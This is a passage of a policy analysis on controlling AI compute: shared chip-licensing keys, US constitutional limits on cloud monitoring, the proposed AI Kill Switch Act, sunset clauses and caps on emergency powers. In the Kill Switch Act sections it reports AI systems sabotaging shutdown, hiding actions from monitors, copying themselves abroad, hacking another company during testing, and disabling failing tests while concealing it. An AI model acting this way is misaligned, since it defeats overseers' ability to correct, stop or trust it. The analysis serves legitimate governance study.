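Signers can abuse the system by refusing to sign or by signing in secret. If three states hold the keys and two must approve an extension, any two can extract concessions from the third by threatening to refuse and let everyone's chips lock down. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could do even more harm, because the lockdown would stop only its rivals.

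Letting a single state extend the current ruleset would remove that threat, but it would also make cheating easier. Suppose five states agree on a new ruleset that blocks training runs above 10^26 operations. One of them then signs a three-month extension of the old ruleset and installs it only in its secret data centre. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they keep allowing large runs while the other four states obey the limit.

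*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses several remedies, which states could combine. Requiring more signatures for an extension forces a cheat to find accomplices, but brings back the danger of blackmail. States could also require proof of which firmware each other's chips are running. But a state might claim to have lost some of its chips in transit when it had really moved them to the secret data centre.

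Numbering signatures would make hidden ones easier to notice. Each state would keep its private key inside a tamper-proof device that added the next serial number to everything it signed. If the other states had seen numbers 41 and 43, they could demand to see number 42. The device could also refuse to sign two rulesets for the same period. Both safeguards depend on no other copy of the key existing. Petrie recommends backups in case the key is accidentally lost, but each backup would weaken the safeguards because it could produce signatures that nobody else sees.

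A public log is another way to expose secret signatures. In Buterin's optional design, the hardware would ignore any signature without proof that it had appeared on a blockchain. The same condition could apply to extensions and individual licences. The other states would then learn of a corrupt deal as soon as anyone used a signature obtained through it, though the log would not prevent the deal itself.

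States may also want to prove that they have not signed a licence. A government that says it has lost 5,000 chips would worry its rivals much less if it could show that nobody had issued licences for them, because the chips would then be useless. A government can prove that it issued a licence by producing it, but proving that it did not would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. Buterin's scheme could not offer this reassurance, because its signatures keep all chips running, including lost ones.

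### Would major states share the keys?

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-off is political, because whoever controls it has power over other countries. Sharing the keys reduces that power, but a large state could still be outvoted. If five states held keys and three signatures were required, any three could slow a type of chip used mainly by one of the others, or threaten to do so until that state shared its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore predicts that major states will insist on a veto. Smaller states might share a key as a bloc, and a few multinational companies might have enough influence to get a vote.

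Vetoes protect the states that hold them but make tightening slower and less likely. The state least worried about AI would in effect set the rules for everyone. If each state has an 80 per cent chance of approving a justified change, four states with vetoes would pass it 41 per cent of the time, and eight would pass it only 17 per cent.

A veto would also not remove a government's worst military fear, which is that a rival could break the restrictions on its own chips and then use its veto to block any change to the rules that still bound everyone else. The study concedes that this possibility alone could make shared rulesets unacceptable to many important states.

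*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives two reasons why leading AI nations might still accept verification hardware. Chip makers would rather meet one international standard than several national ones, and governments that already restrict exports would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. The second reason appeals mainly to a government that alone can license the chips. If other states could license them too, the United States could no longer disable a chip that had been smuggled to China.

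Foreign buyers have a stronger interest in shared keys. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia might worry less about an American kill switch if a licence from any one of several governments would keep its chips running. Shared keys could therefore help American companies sell abroad. But the United States is extending its control over how foreign firms use American chips, so it seems unlikely to give up part of that control soon.

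Buterin's scheme requires more, because every government would have to let three outside bodies switch off its industrial AI hardware. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes a critic who called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. He continues to argue for shared control in a new essay, where he rejects the idea that safety should depend on one company with a decisive lead and calls for cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

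A single country could divide the keys among its own institutions without waiting for a treaty. This would avoid disputes over sovereignty, but the same legislature, courts and police would have authority over all the key-holders. A government with a majority in the legislature could replace key-holders or make it a crime for them to refuse to sign, so the keys would protect people only as well as the laws that govern the key-holders.

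## Caps set by law

Legal caps bar officials from demanding, reading or stopping certain things. They depend on a court, a legislature or a company to notice a breach and object. In the United States, the hardest caps to remove are those in the Constitution, because Congress cannot repeal them by an ordinary vote.

### What the American constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the right not to speak. Lu applies both to cloud companies and finds that their protection depends on what the government asks for.

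The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to facts about a customer's cloud usage. It covers information only if people can reasonably expect it to stay private, and under *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case about dialled telephone numbers, they lose that protection for facts they hand to a company in the ordinary course of business. Appeals courts have since applied the same rule to IP addresses. Cloud companies record hours and hardware for billing, so Lu expects courts to treat those records the same way.

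A duty to report usage would probably survive a First Amendment challenge too. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* lets the government make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if doing so is not unduly burdensome. The number of chips a customer used and the hours it used them are facts of this kind. If the provider also had to report whether the customer's model could help criminals, it would have to form an opinion about a model it usually cannot see. That requirement would fall outside *Zauderer*, and a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

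Content is better protected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt data with keys that the provider does not hold. They also sell confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while it is being processed. Lu compares a customer who uses these services to someone who locks a briefcase, and a few lower courts have accepted similar comparisons for encrypted files and laptops. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like a foreign language, which police have always been free to translate. Lu's comparison is stronger, because nobody can guess a modern key the way they could learn a language.

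The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital data. In *Carpenter* (2018) it protected records of a phone's location even though the phone company held them, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life. A cloud customer could use the same reasoning against very detailed usage reports. If a provider sampled every machine often enough to reveal a model's design, the reports would be more like a location history than a phone bill. No court has yet decided how detailed usage records can be and still count as ordinary.

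### When a cloud company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and anyone acting as its agent, but not a company that searches data for its own reasons. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. Google searches for them voluntarily, and an appeals court held in *United States v. Miller* (2020) that it was not acting for the government. Lu thinks the draft cloud rule of 2024 would have passed the same test, because providers had to report only what they already knew. A rule that made them inspect customers' training data probably would not.

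Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the government searches further than a company did when a government employee is the first person to open a file that software flagged. Two have found that it does, and two have found that it does not. Any system that monitored thousands of machines would depend on automatic flags, so its legality might vary from one part of the country to another.

Judges also disagree about consent. An appeals court held in 2010 that an internet provider's terms did not remove the privacy of a customer's emails, but a federal court held in 2020 that a Microsoft customer had agreed to scanning by accepting the terms of service. The large cloud companies' current terms leave customers in control of their data. If courts treat terms of service as decisive, a provider could remove much of this constitutional cap by rewriting its terms, and a government that buys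 a lot of cloud computing could encourage it to do so.

### Forcing a company to write a decryption tool

In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never settled the question.

Lu argues that cloud companies would have a strong case against back doors. Courts have recognized since the 1990s that code can be a form of speech, and these companies use encryption to express a public promise of privacy, which a back door would contradict. A back door into every account would be far too broad, because only a tiny share of the data could concern a dangerous model. A determined customer could also get around it by adding another layer of encryption.

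This is the least certain part of Lu's analysis. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and some scholars would classify a decryption tool as functional. CALEA, the 1994 wiretapping law, has required telephone companies to build surveillance functions for three decades, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. But it does not require companies to break encryption when they lack the key.

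The table sets these arguments against the steps by which officials could tighten a light system. The last row goes beyond Lu's study.

| Step | Probable position in the United States | What courts have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Report who used how much compute, and when | Lawful | How detailed usage data can become before *Carpenter* protects it |
| Lower the threshold or cover more firms | Lawful, if reporting stays cheap | When the burden on a small provider becomes undue |
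| Make providers judge whether a model is dangerous | Doubtful, because it demands an opinion | Whether national security would justify it |
| Make providers inspect customers' data | A search, which normally needs a warrant | Whether terms of service count as consent |
| Make providers write decryption tools | Compelled speech, according to Lu | Almost everything, since the Apple dispute ended without a ruling |
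| Make chips refuse unlicensed training runs | Unclear | Whether training a model is protected speech, so that a licence would be censorship in advance |

The constitutional line falls between usage and content, which is also where light monitoring normally stops. It restricts blanket inspection more than inspection in a particular case, because a judge can issue a warrant for one customer's data and police can sometimes search without one when waiting would be dangerous. But if only the customer has the encryption key, even a valid warrant may not get officials any data they can read.

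The Fourth Amendment also gives little protection to foreigners outside the United States. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. American compute rules have mostly targeted foreign customers, who are least able to rely on this cap.

### A shutdown without a kill-switch law

The American government has already used a law that Congress wrote for exports to issue an order that led to the shutdown of frontier AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including foreign employees inside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America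 Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Anthropic says the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the public learned little else. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow weakness that other public models shared, while David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix it. The government published no threshold or technical finding, and nobody independent reviewed the decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how dangerous the weakness was, so they cannot tell whether the order was a justified tightening or an expansion.

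Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, which is part of the problem because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard.

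### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a power openly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. At the $5.60 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the 2023 order. Because the limit is set in dollars, the equivalent number of operations rises as computing gets cheaper, and would reach about 4 × 10^25 if prices halved.

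A company falls under the bill only if it also offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts anyone who provides a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would therefore not cover a well-funded start-up that had trained a powerful model but not yet sold it, or an army running its own model.

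Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
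- a system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that one of these has occurred, they may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary acts through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. All of these officials serve under the president.

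Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a firm that earns $500 million a year, the higher fine is about fifteen times its daily revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and a company close to a valuable breakthrough might be willing to pay it. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

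The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Orders have no time limit, and the Act has no expiry date.

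CISA could also widen the Act's reach by lowering both dollar thresholds through regulation, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days and then every year. Widening the definition of an incident would need a new law, since that definition is not among those CISA would have to update.

The bill is still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it has not passed by 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

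### Who decides, what stops, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The bill addresses some of these questions better than others.

The Act is clearest about who decides, but critics question whether that person can be trusted. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the catch is that the Trump administration would make the decision. A later president would inherit the same power. Consultation doesn't require anyone else's approval, so the Act lacks the protection of dividing keys among independent parties.

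It is less certain what an order would stop, because it binds only the company that runs the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that someone else may be able to intervene instead, such as the operator of a network or data centre. If a model had copied itself to rented machines abroad, its developer might be unable to switch it off. Cutting the electricity is not a dependable substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough, and that backup generators might keep the machines running anyway. The paper criticizes current proposals for settling who should decide while neglecting how to carry out the decision.

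The trigger is both too narrow and too broad. The sponsors' announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened. Officials could not use the Act if they had only credible evidence that a model still in training could help its users make a biological weapon.

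The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI could therefore argue that the definition would not have covered the incident that gave the bill its urgency. The Secretary could reply that a test stops being a test once the model attacks another company, but they would be arguing about this during the emergency.

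However, three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. A coding assistant that quietly disables a failing test and hides this from a monitor has arguably concealed an action and pursued an unintended goal. Models do such things often enough that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. A company's main protection would be the duty to act proportionately, which it would need a court to enforce.

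The Act's sponsors argue that it would fill a gap in the law. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees companies can stop their own systems. Moran, who wants AI to keep advancing, presents the bill as a way to keep humans in control. In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress must act this year because advanced models are already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

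Some opponents think a compulsory switch would make AI less safe. The strongest statement of this view is the headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Another opinion piece, in CyberScoop, says American AI agents would become "weak-by-design" and compares the switch to the Clipper chip, though it concedes that Clipper posed a different danger, to the secrecy of messages. The security objection is weaker here than against chip licences because the government would hold no key. An attacker would have to break into a company's own controls, which a responsible developer needs anyway.

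The Act would improve on the June shutdown by naming the grounds for an order, requiring a report to Congress and giving the company a route to court. But nothing in its text limits the government's existing power to shut down a model under export law, so an official who found the Act's conditions inconvenient could use that power instead.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Its supporters hope lawmakers will reconsider the power once the panic has passed and they know how officials have used it.

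Legal time limits on emergency powers have a mixed record. Britain passed a temporary terrorism law in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. The Patriot Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress repeatedly renewed one of the other two, Section 215, before it lapsed.

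Some sunset clauses have worked as intended. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 2007 Canada's parliament let two anti-terrorism powers lapse, compulsory questioning and preventive arrest, though a later parliament restored both in 2013.

Legislators can also expand a power when they renew it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. Congress renewed it the first three times it was due to expire, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 Congress also widened the definition of companies that must help, reportedly because a secret court had ruled that the old definition didn't cover a data-centre business. Lawmakers who wanted to keep the basic power had only weeks to accept or reject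 the whole package.

How long a temporary power lasts depends heavily on how likely lawmakers are to renew it. If a two-year power has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, the chance that it is renewed five times and lasts beyond its tenth year is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each renewal has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 3 per cent. A sunset clause is therefore most useful if lawmakers receive evidence that could change their minds, and if voters can also see that evidence, which they could not with Section 215.

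### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

Americans have already tried to put a general limit on emergency powers. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared emergency since 1933, with four declarations still in force. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. A declaration now expires after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

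Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each chamber, without the president's approval. In 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot undo executive decisions that way. Since a 1985 amendment, Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto to end an emergency, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

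The limit has hardly constrained presidents since then. A president can renew an emergency by issuing a short notice. The first one declared under the Act, over the seizure of American hostages in Iran in November 1979, was still in force in 2025, long after the hostages came home. More than 40 emergencies were in force that year, most of them as the legal basis for economic sanctions. For over four decades neither chamber voted on ending one. In 2019 both voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to fund a wall on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature, a month before he planned to end it himself.

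Two of these emergencies are directly connected to compute. The law behind American export controls expired in August 2001, and President Bush kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency. That arrangement lasted 17 years, until Congress passed a new law without an expiry date. The draft cloud rule of 2024 also relied on an emergency, one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. A light monitoring system can thus start as an emergency measure under a nine-year-old declaration, without any new danger.

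These long emergencies show that requiring yearly renewal is a very weak cap when the official who holds the power is the one who renews it. Not all of them are abuses, since many support sanctions that Congress approves of and would probably have authorized anyway.

### Growing majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks. The president could act alone for only a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Another two months would require a 60 per cent majority, the next two 70 per cent, and every extension after that 80 per cent. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with the best reason to look for abuse would see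 the secret evidence.

Ackerman's rule reverses American practice. Under the National Emergencies Act, opponents need two-thirds of Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, whereas his rule would let 21 of the 100 senators end one after about six months. An emergency would still be easy to approve at the start, when delay is most dangerous, but almost impossible to make permanent without very broad agreement.

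The rule suits a short crisis better than a long one. Officials would need one ordinary majority vote to stop a single training run for two months. A one-year pause in AI development would need six votes, three of them at 80 per cent, and a two-year pause would need nine votes at 80 per cent. A small party could end a pause before the danger had passed, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes.

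South Africa's constitution contains a milder version, which the government was able to avoid using. Parliament must approve any state of emergency that lasts longer than 21 days, and every extension after the first needs a 60 per cent vote. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It stayed in force for two years. A rising majority requirement restrains officials only if they have no easier power to use, and American officials could use export law.

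Chips could enforce part of Ackerman's idea. A strict ruleset might need signatures from three of five signers for its first two months, four for the next two and all five after that. If the signatures expired, the device would return to the looser rules. The device would need a reliable clock, and the signers would need to be independent of each other.

### What law can and cannot do

A judge can examine why an official wants to tighten the rules, whereas a chip can only count things like signatures and operations. The judge can demand the evidence, hear the company's answer, and refuse a request that is really meant to punish a critic. Legal rules can also cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers found it very hard to define "phoning home" precisely enough for a machine to check, but a statute could forbid using monitoring data for any purpose other than preventing a catastrophe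 and leave the hard cases to a court.

Law can also deal with abuse after it happens. Singapore's 2021 contact-tracing law made unauthorized use of the data a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. A court can exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, and a legislature can compensate a company that officials halted by mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide compensation, although a mistaken shutdown could be very expensive.

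However, one legislature cannot bind the next. Congress could pass Ackerman's rule as a statute, and a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority on the first day of a crisis, though the repeal would have to pass in public, which would give opponents some warning. Constitutional limits last longer, but judges can reinterpret them, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter* to expand privacy protection.

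Secrecy is the more serious weakness. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the ordinary wiretap laws the only legal basis for tapping communications inside the United States. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants the 1978 law required. The public learned of this only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which legalized much of the collection, instead of insisting on its original limit. It also gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

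People who suspected that the NSA was watching them also struggled to have their cases heard. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. A company whose chips had secretly begun to send more data to an agency could face the same obstacle. If chips ignored any update that did not appear in a public log, the company would at least have evidence of the change, but engineers would have to build that requirement into the chips beforehand.

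## What a cap does to the insurance value

The formula for the system's value can show when a cap on tightening is worth the emergencies it puts out of officials' reach.

### The formula with a cap

Let *m* be the share of relevant emergencies that officials can deal with while staying within the cap, and let *q′* be the added chance of expansion with the cap in place. The net value of the system is then

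*V = mp(s₁ − s₀)L − C − q′H*

In the base example, the uncapped system had an expected benefit of 30, a running cost of 2 and an expected harm from expansion of 10, so it was worth 18. Suppose, again for illustration, that a capped system can still respond to 60 per cent of emergencies and that the cap cuts the chance of expansion from 10 to 2 per cent. The expected benefit falls to 18 and the expected harm to 2. The running cost stays at 2, so the capped system is worth 14.

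The cap therefore makes the system less valuable when *H*, the harm from expansion, is 100. But as *H* rises, the uncapped system loses value five times as fast as the capped one. At 150 both are worth 13, and beyond that the capped system is worth more. The uncapped system's value falls to zero when *H* reaches 280, and the capped system's when *H* reaches 800.

In general, a cap pays for itself if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it gives up:

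*(q − q′)H > (1 − m)p(s₁ − s₀)L*

With *H* at 100, the cap in the example prevents 8 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if it removes at most 8 of the 30 in expected benefit. The capped system would still have to cover at least 73 per cent of emergencies.

Counting the emergencies a cap covers can mislead, because the ones outside it may be the worst. Suppose that tightening averts an average loss of 500 in emergencies within the cap and 1,750 in those beyond it. The overall average is still 1,000, but the capped system's benefit falls to 9 and its value to 5. A cap that allows only reports has this weakness, because it fails when a company knows the danger and refuses to stop.

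Officials who reach the cap might also improvise something harsher. In the earlier example, a light system was worth an extra 10 because it made a crude crackdown less likely. If it has that effect only in emergencies within the cap, the capped system gains 6 rather than 10, and the cap is worth having only if *H* exceeds 200.

### Room for a bargain

The comparison so far assumes that somebody builds the system, which depends on people who disagree about *H*. A supporter who puts *H* at 50 values the uncapped system at 23 and the capped one at 15. A critic who puts it at 400 values the uncapped system at −12 and the capped one at 8. The supporter would rather have no cap, but both prefer the capped system to no system. A critic who puts *H* at 1,000 would still reject both systems.

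Suppose a legislature has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the uncapped system and a 60 per cent chance of adopting the capped one. If having no system is worth zero, the expected values are 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 and 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. The cap raises the expected value of the insurance even though it makes the finished system less valuable. A 39 per cent chance of adopting the capped system would have been enough. But if the uncapped system had an 80 per cent chance, its expected value would be 14.4, which is more than the 14 the capped system would be worth if its adoption were certain.

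### Do guarantees change minds?

The best experiments on this question concern contact tracing. In *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Baobao Zhang, Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans to judge imaginary apps with randomly varied features. Only decentralized data storage significantly raised people's stated willingness to download the app. In *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James reported a similar experiment in Britain, where participants preferred a centralized system run by the National Health Service. Reminding some of them about data breaches made no significant difference. People who trust an institution may not want technical protection from it, so a cap probably helps most where trust in the government is low.

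Stated preferences are also a weak guide to behaviour. Most people in Singapore adopted its contact-tracing app, partly because they expected it to become compulsory, even though it protected privacy much less than Apple and Google's system.

For states, the record from arms control is mixed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets an inspected site shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The American chemical industry, which had helped to work out the inspection rules, lobbied the Senate to ratify it, though the industry also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly because it said the system would expose business and defence secrets, although the draft contained similar protections. Such protections may have been necessary to win support for the chemical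 treaty, but they were not enough to win American support for the biological weapons draft.

How dangerous a state thinks the race is may matter more than any guarantee. In the earlier model of two rival states, a state might have an 80 per cent chance of winning an unrestrained race, with a win worth 1.5 times as much to it as an agreement. If it put the chance of the race ending in catastrophe at 20 per cent, it would still join the agreement, because racing would be worth only 0.96 times as much (1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 10 per cent, racing would be worth 1.08 times as much and the state would refuse, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the weaker state could then offer concessions.

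Among companies, Nvidia's conduct is the most direct evidence. The company campaigned against kill switches, then required its overseas customers to use a tool that reports where chips are but cannot shut them down. This suggests that a cap on enforcement can determine whether a supplier cooperates. It is weaker evidence of customers' willingness to cooperate, because they had little choice.

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a legislative test. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, a revised text from July 2025, already allowed alternatives to location pings. When the industry objected to the bill, supporters stressed that it covered only data-centre chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A year later, a House committee had advanced the bill with significant support from both parties,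 as reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an item posted by Senator Banks's office. The narrower scope may have made the bill easier to vote for. But reports of smuggling gave lawmakers another reason to support it, and the chip industry's association still opposed it after the changes.

### A promise that officials may want to break

A cap can win support only if people believe in it, and the Chip Security Act shows how hard that is to achieve. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it cites says only that the Act does not require one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critical analysis, points out that the bill also orders officials to study mechanisms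 that would check a chip's workload, slow it down or switch it off. A sceptical company could reasonably conclude that the clause covers only the first version of the rules and that the next version will include the mechanisms being studied.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams there. But people know that the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it, so they build. The promise fails even though the government means well, because breaking it will later be the best choice and everyone can see this in advance.

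A promise never to tighten compute monitoring beyond a certain point has the same flaw. In an emergency that the capped system could not handle, a conscientious official would want to break the promise, and most voters would probably agree. Critics who foresee this will discount the cap even if they trust the current government, so a cap that officials can lift may not win the extra support it was meant to attract. A cap that is impossible to lift wins that support, but it prevents officials from tightening monitoring enough in the worst emergencies.

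In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos consider someone who will learn later how urgently they need money, but expects to be tempted to overspend. Nobody else can check how urgent the need is. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to let the person spend freely up to a limit and refuse anything above it, however urgent they say the need is. The paper suggests the same reasoning could apply to constitutional limits on government spending. For compute monitoring, it would mean wide discretion below a hard cap.

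That answer assumes that outsiders cannot check the need. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared relaxed this assumption in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). If checking takes little enough effort, the best rule has an escape clause. The official acts freely below the limit, but must submit to a check to go above it and then gets whatever the evidence justifies.

The choice between a hard cap and one that can be lifted therefore depends largely on whether someone independent can quickly confirm an AI emergency. This is difficult at present, as the dispute over the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 showed. Better tests of dangerous abilities would strengthen the case for a cap that can be lifted.

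The formula can include a procedure for lifting the cap. Suppose the procedure works in time in half of the emergencies that need more than the cap allows, but also lets through a quarter of the abuse that a hard cap would have stopped. Then *m* rises from 60 to 80 per cent and *q′* from 2 to 4 per cent.

| Harm from expansion (*H*) | No cap | Liftable cap | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
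| 200 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| 400 | −12 | 6 | 8 |

On these figures, the liftable cap is the best of the three when *H* is between 100 and 300. Different chances of adoption could still reverse the ranking. If *H* is 100 and the hard cap has a 60 per cent chance of adoption, the liftable cap needs at least a 47 per cent chance to match it. It would fall short if critics saw the escape clause as a loophole.

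### Delay, publicity and cost

Officials can make a cap harder to lift without making it impossible, for example by imposing a waiting period. Suppose an alarm is equally likely on any day of a 10^26 run on 40,000 H100 chips, which lasts about 97 days. With a seven-day wait, there is a 93 per cent chance that the run would still be going when the new powers took effect. The chance falls to 69 per cent with a 30-day wait and 8 per cent with a 90-day wait. A hard cap built into chips amounts to a delay of several years, because a government can eventually replace the chips.

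A delay hurts an honest official more than a dishonest one who can wait a month. It protects people only if somebody uses the time to object, so the change has to be public. Chips could refuse a stricter ruleset until it had been in a public log for a week. The announcement would warn the target, who might hurry the run or copy the model elsewhere. This is less of a problem for measures that work through the owner's chips, because the owner would have to install the update and so would learn of it anyway. But a public log would largely prevent officials from watching a company without its knowledge.

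A law could also attach a penalty to lifting the cap, such as making the government compensate every company it halted or triggering an independent inquiry. If stopping a run cost the government $5 billion, an official who expected to avert a loss of $1,000 billion would still go ahead, while one who wanted to punish a critic might not. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov showed in a 2013 comment on the Amador paper that the best rule can include deliberately wasting resources in this way, even in a simple version of the model. In practice taxpayers would pay the compensation, so it would restrain officials only if voters or the legislature held them responsible. Officials could not pass on the burden of Buterin's shared signature so easily, because a government that stops its rivals' chips also stops its own.

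### Deep scrutiny of a few large users

Officials can tighten a monitoring system by looking more closely at those it already covers or by covering more people. A promising compromise allows only the first. In an emergency, officials could inspect the largest computing operations without notice, take machine-level readings, demand proof of what the chips were doing and halt a run. Even then, they could not extend the system to small users or read the content of anyone's work.

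The compromise would probably lower both *q* and *H*, since misuse would mainly hurt a few rich companies that can afford lawyers. If it still covered 80 per cent of emergencies, cut *q* to 3 per cent and halved *H* to 50, it would be worth 24 − 2 − 1.5 = 20.5, more than the uncapped system.

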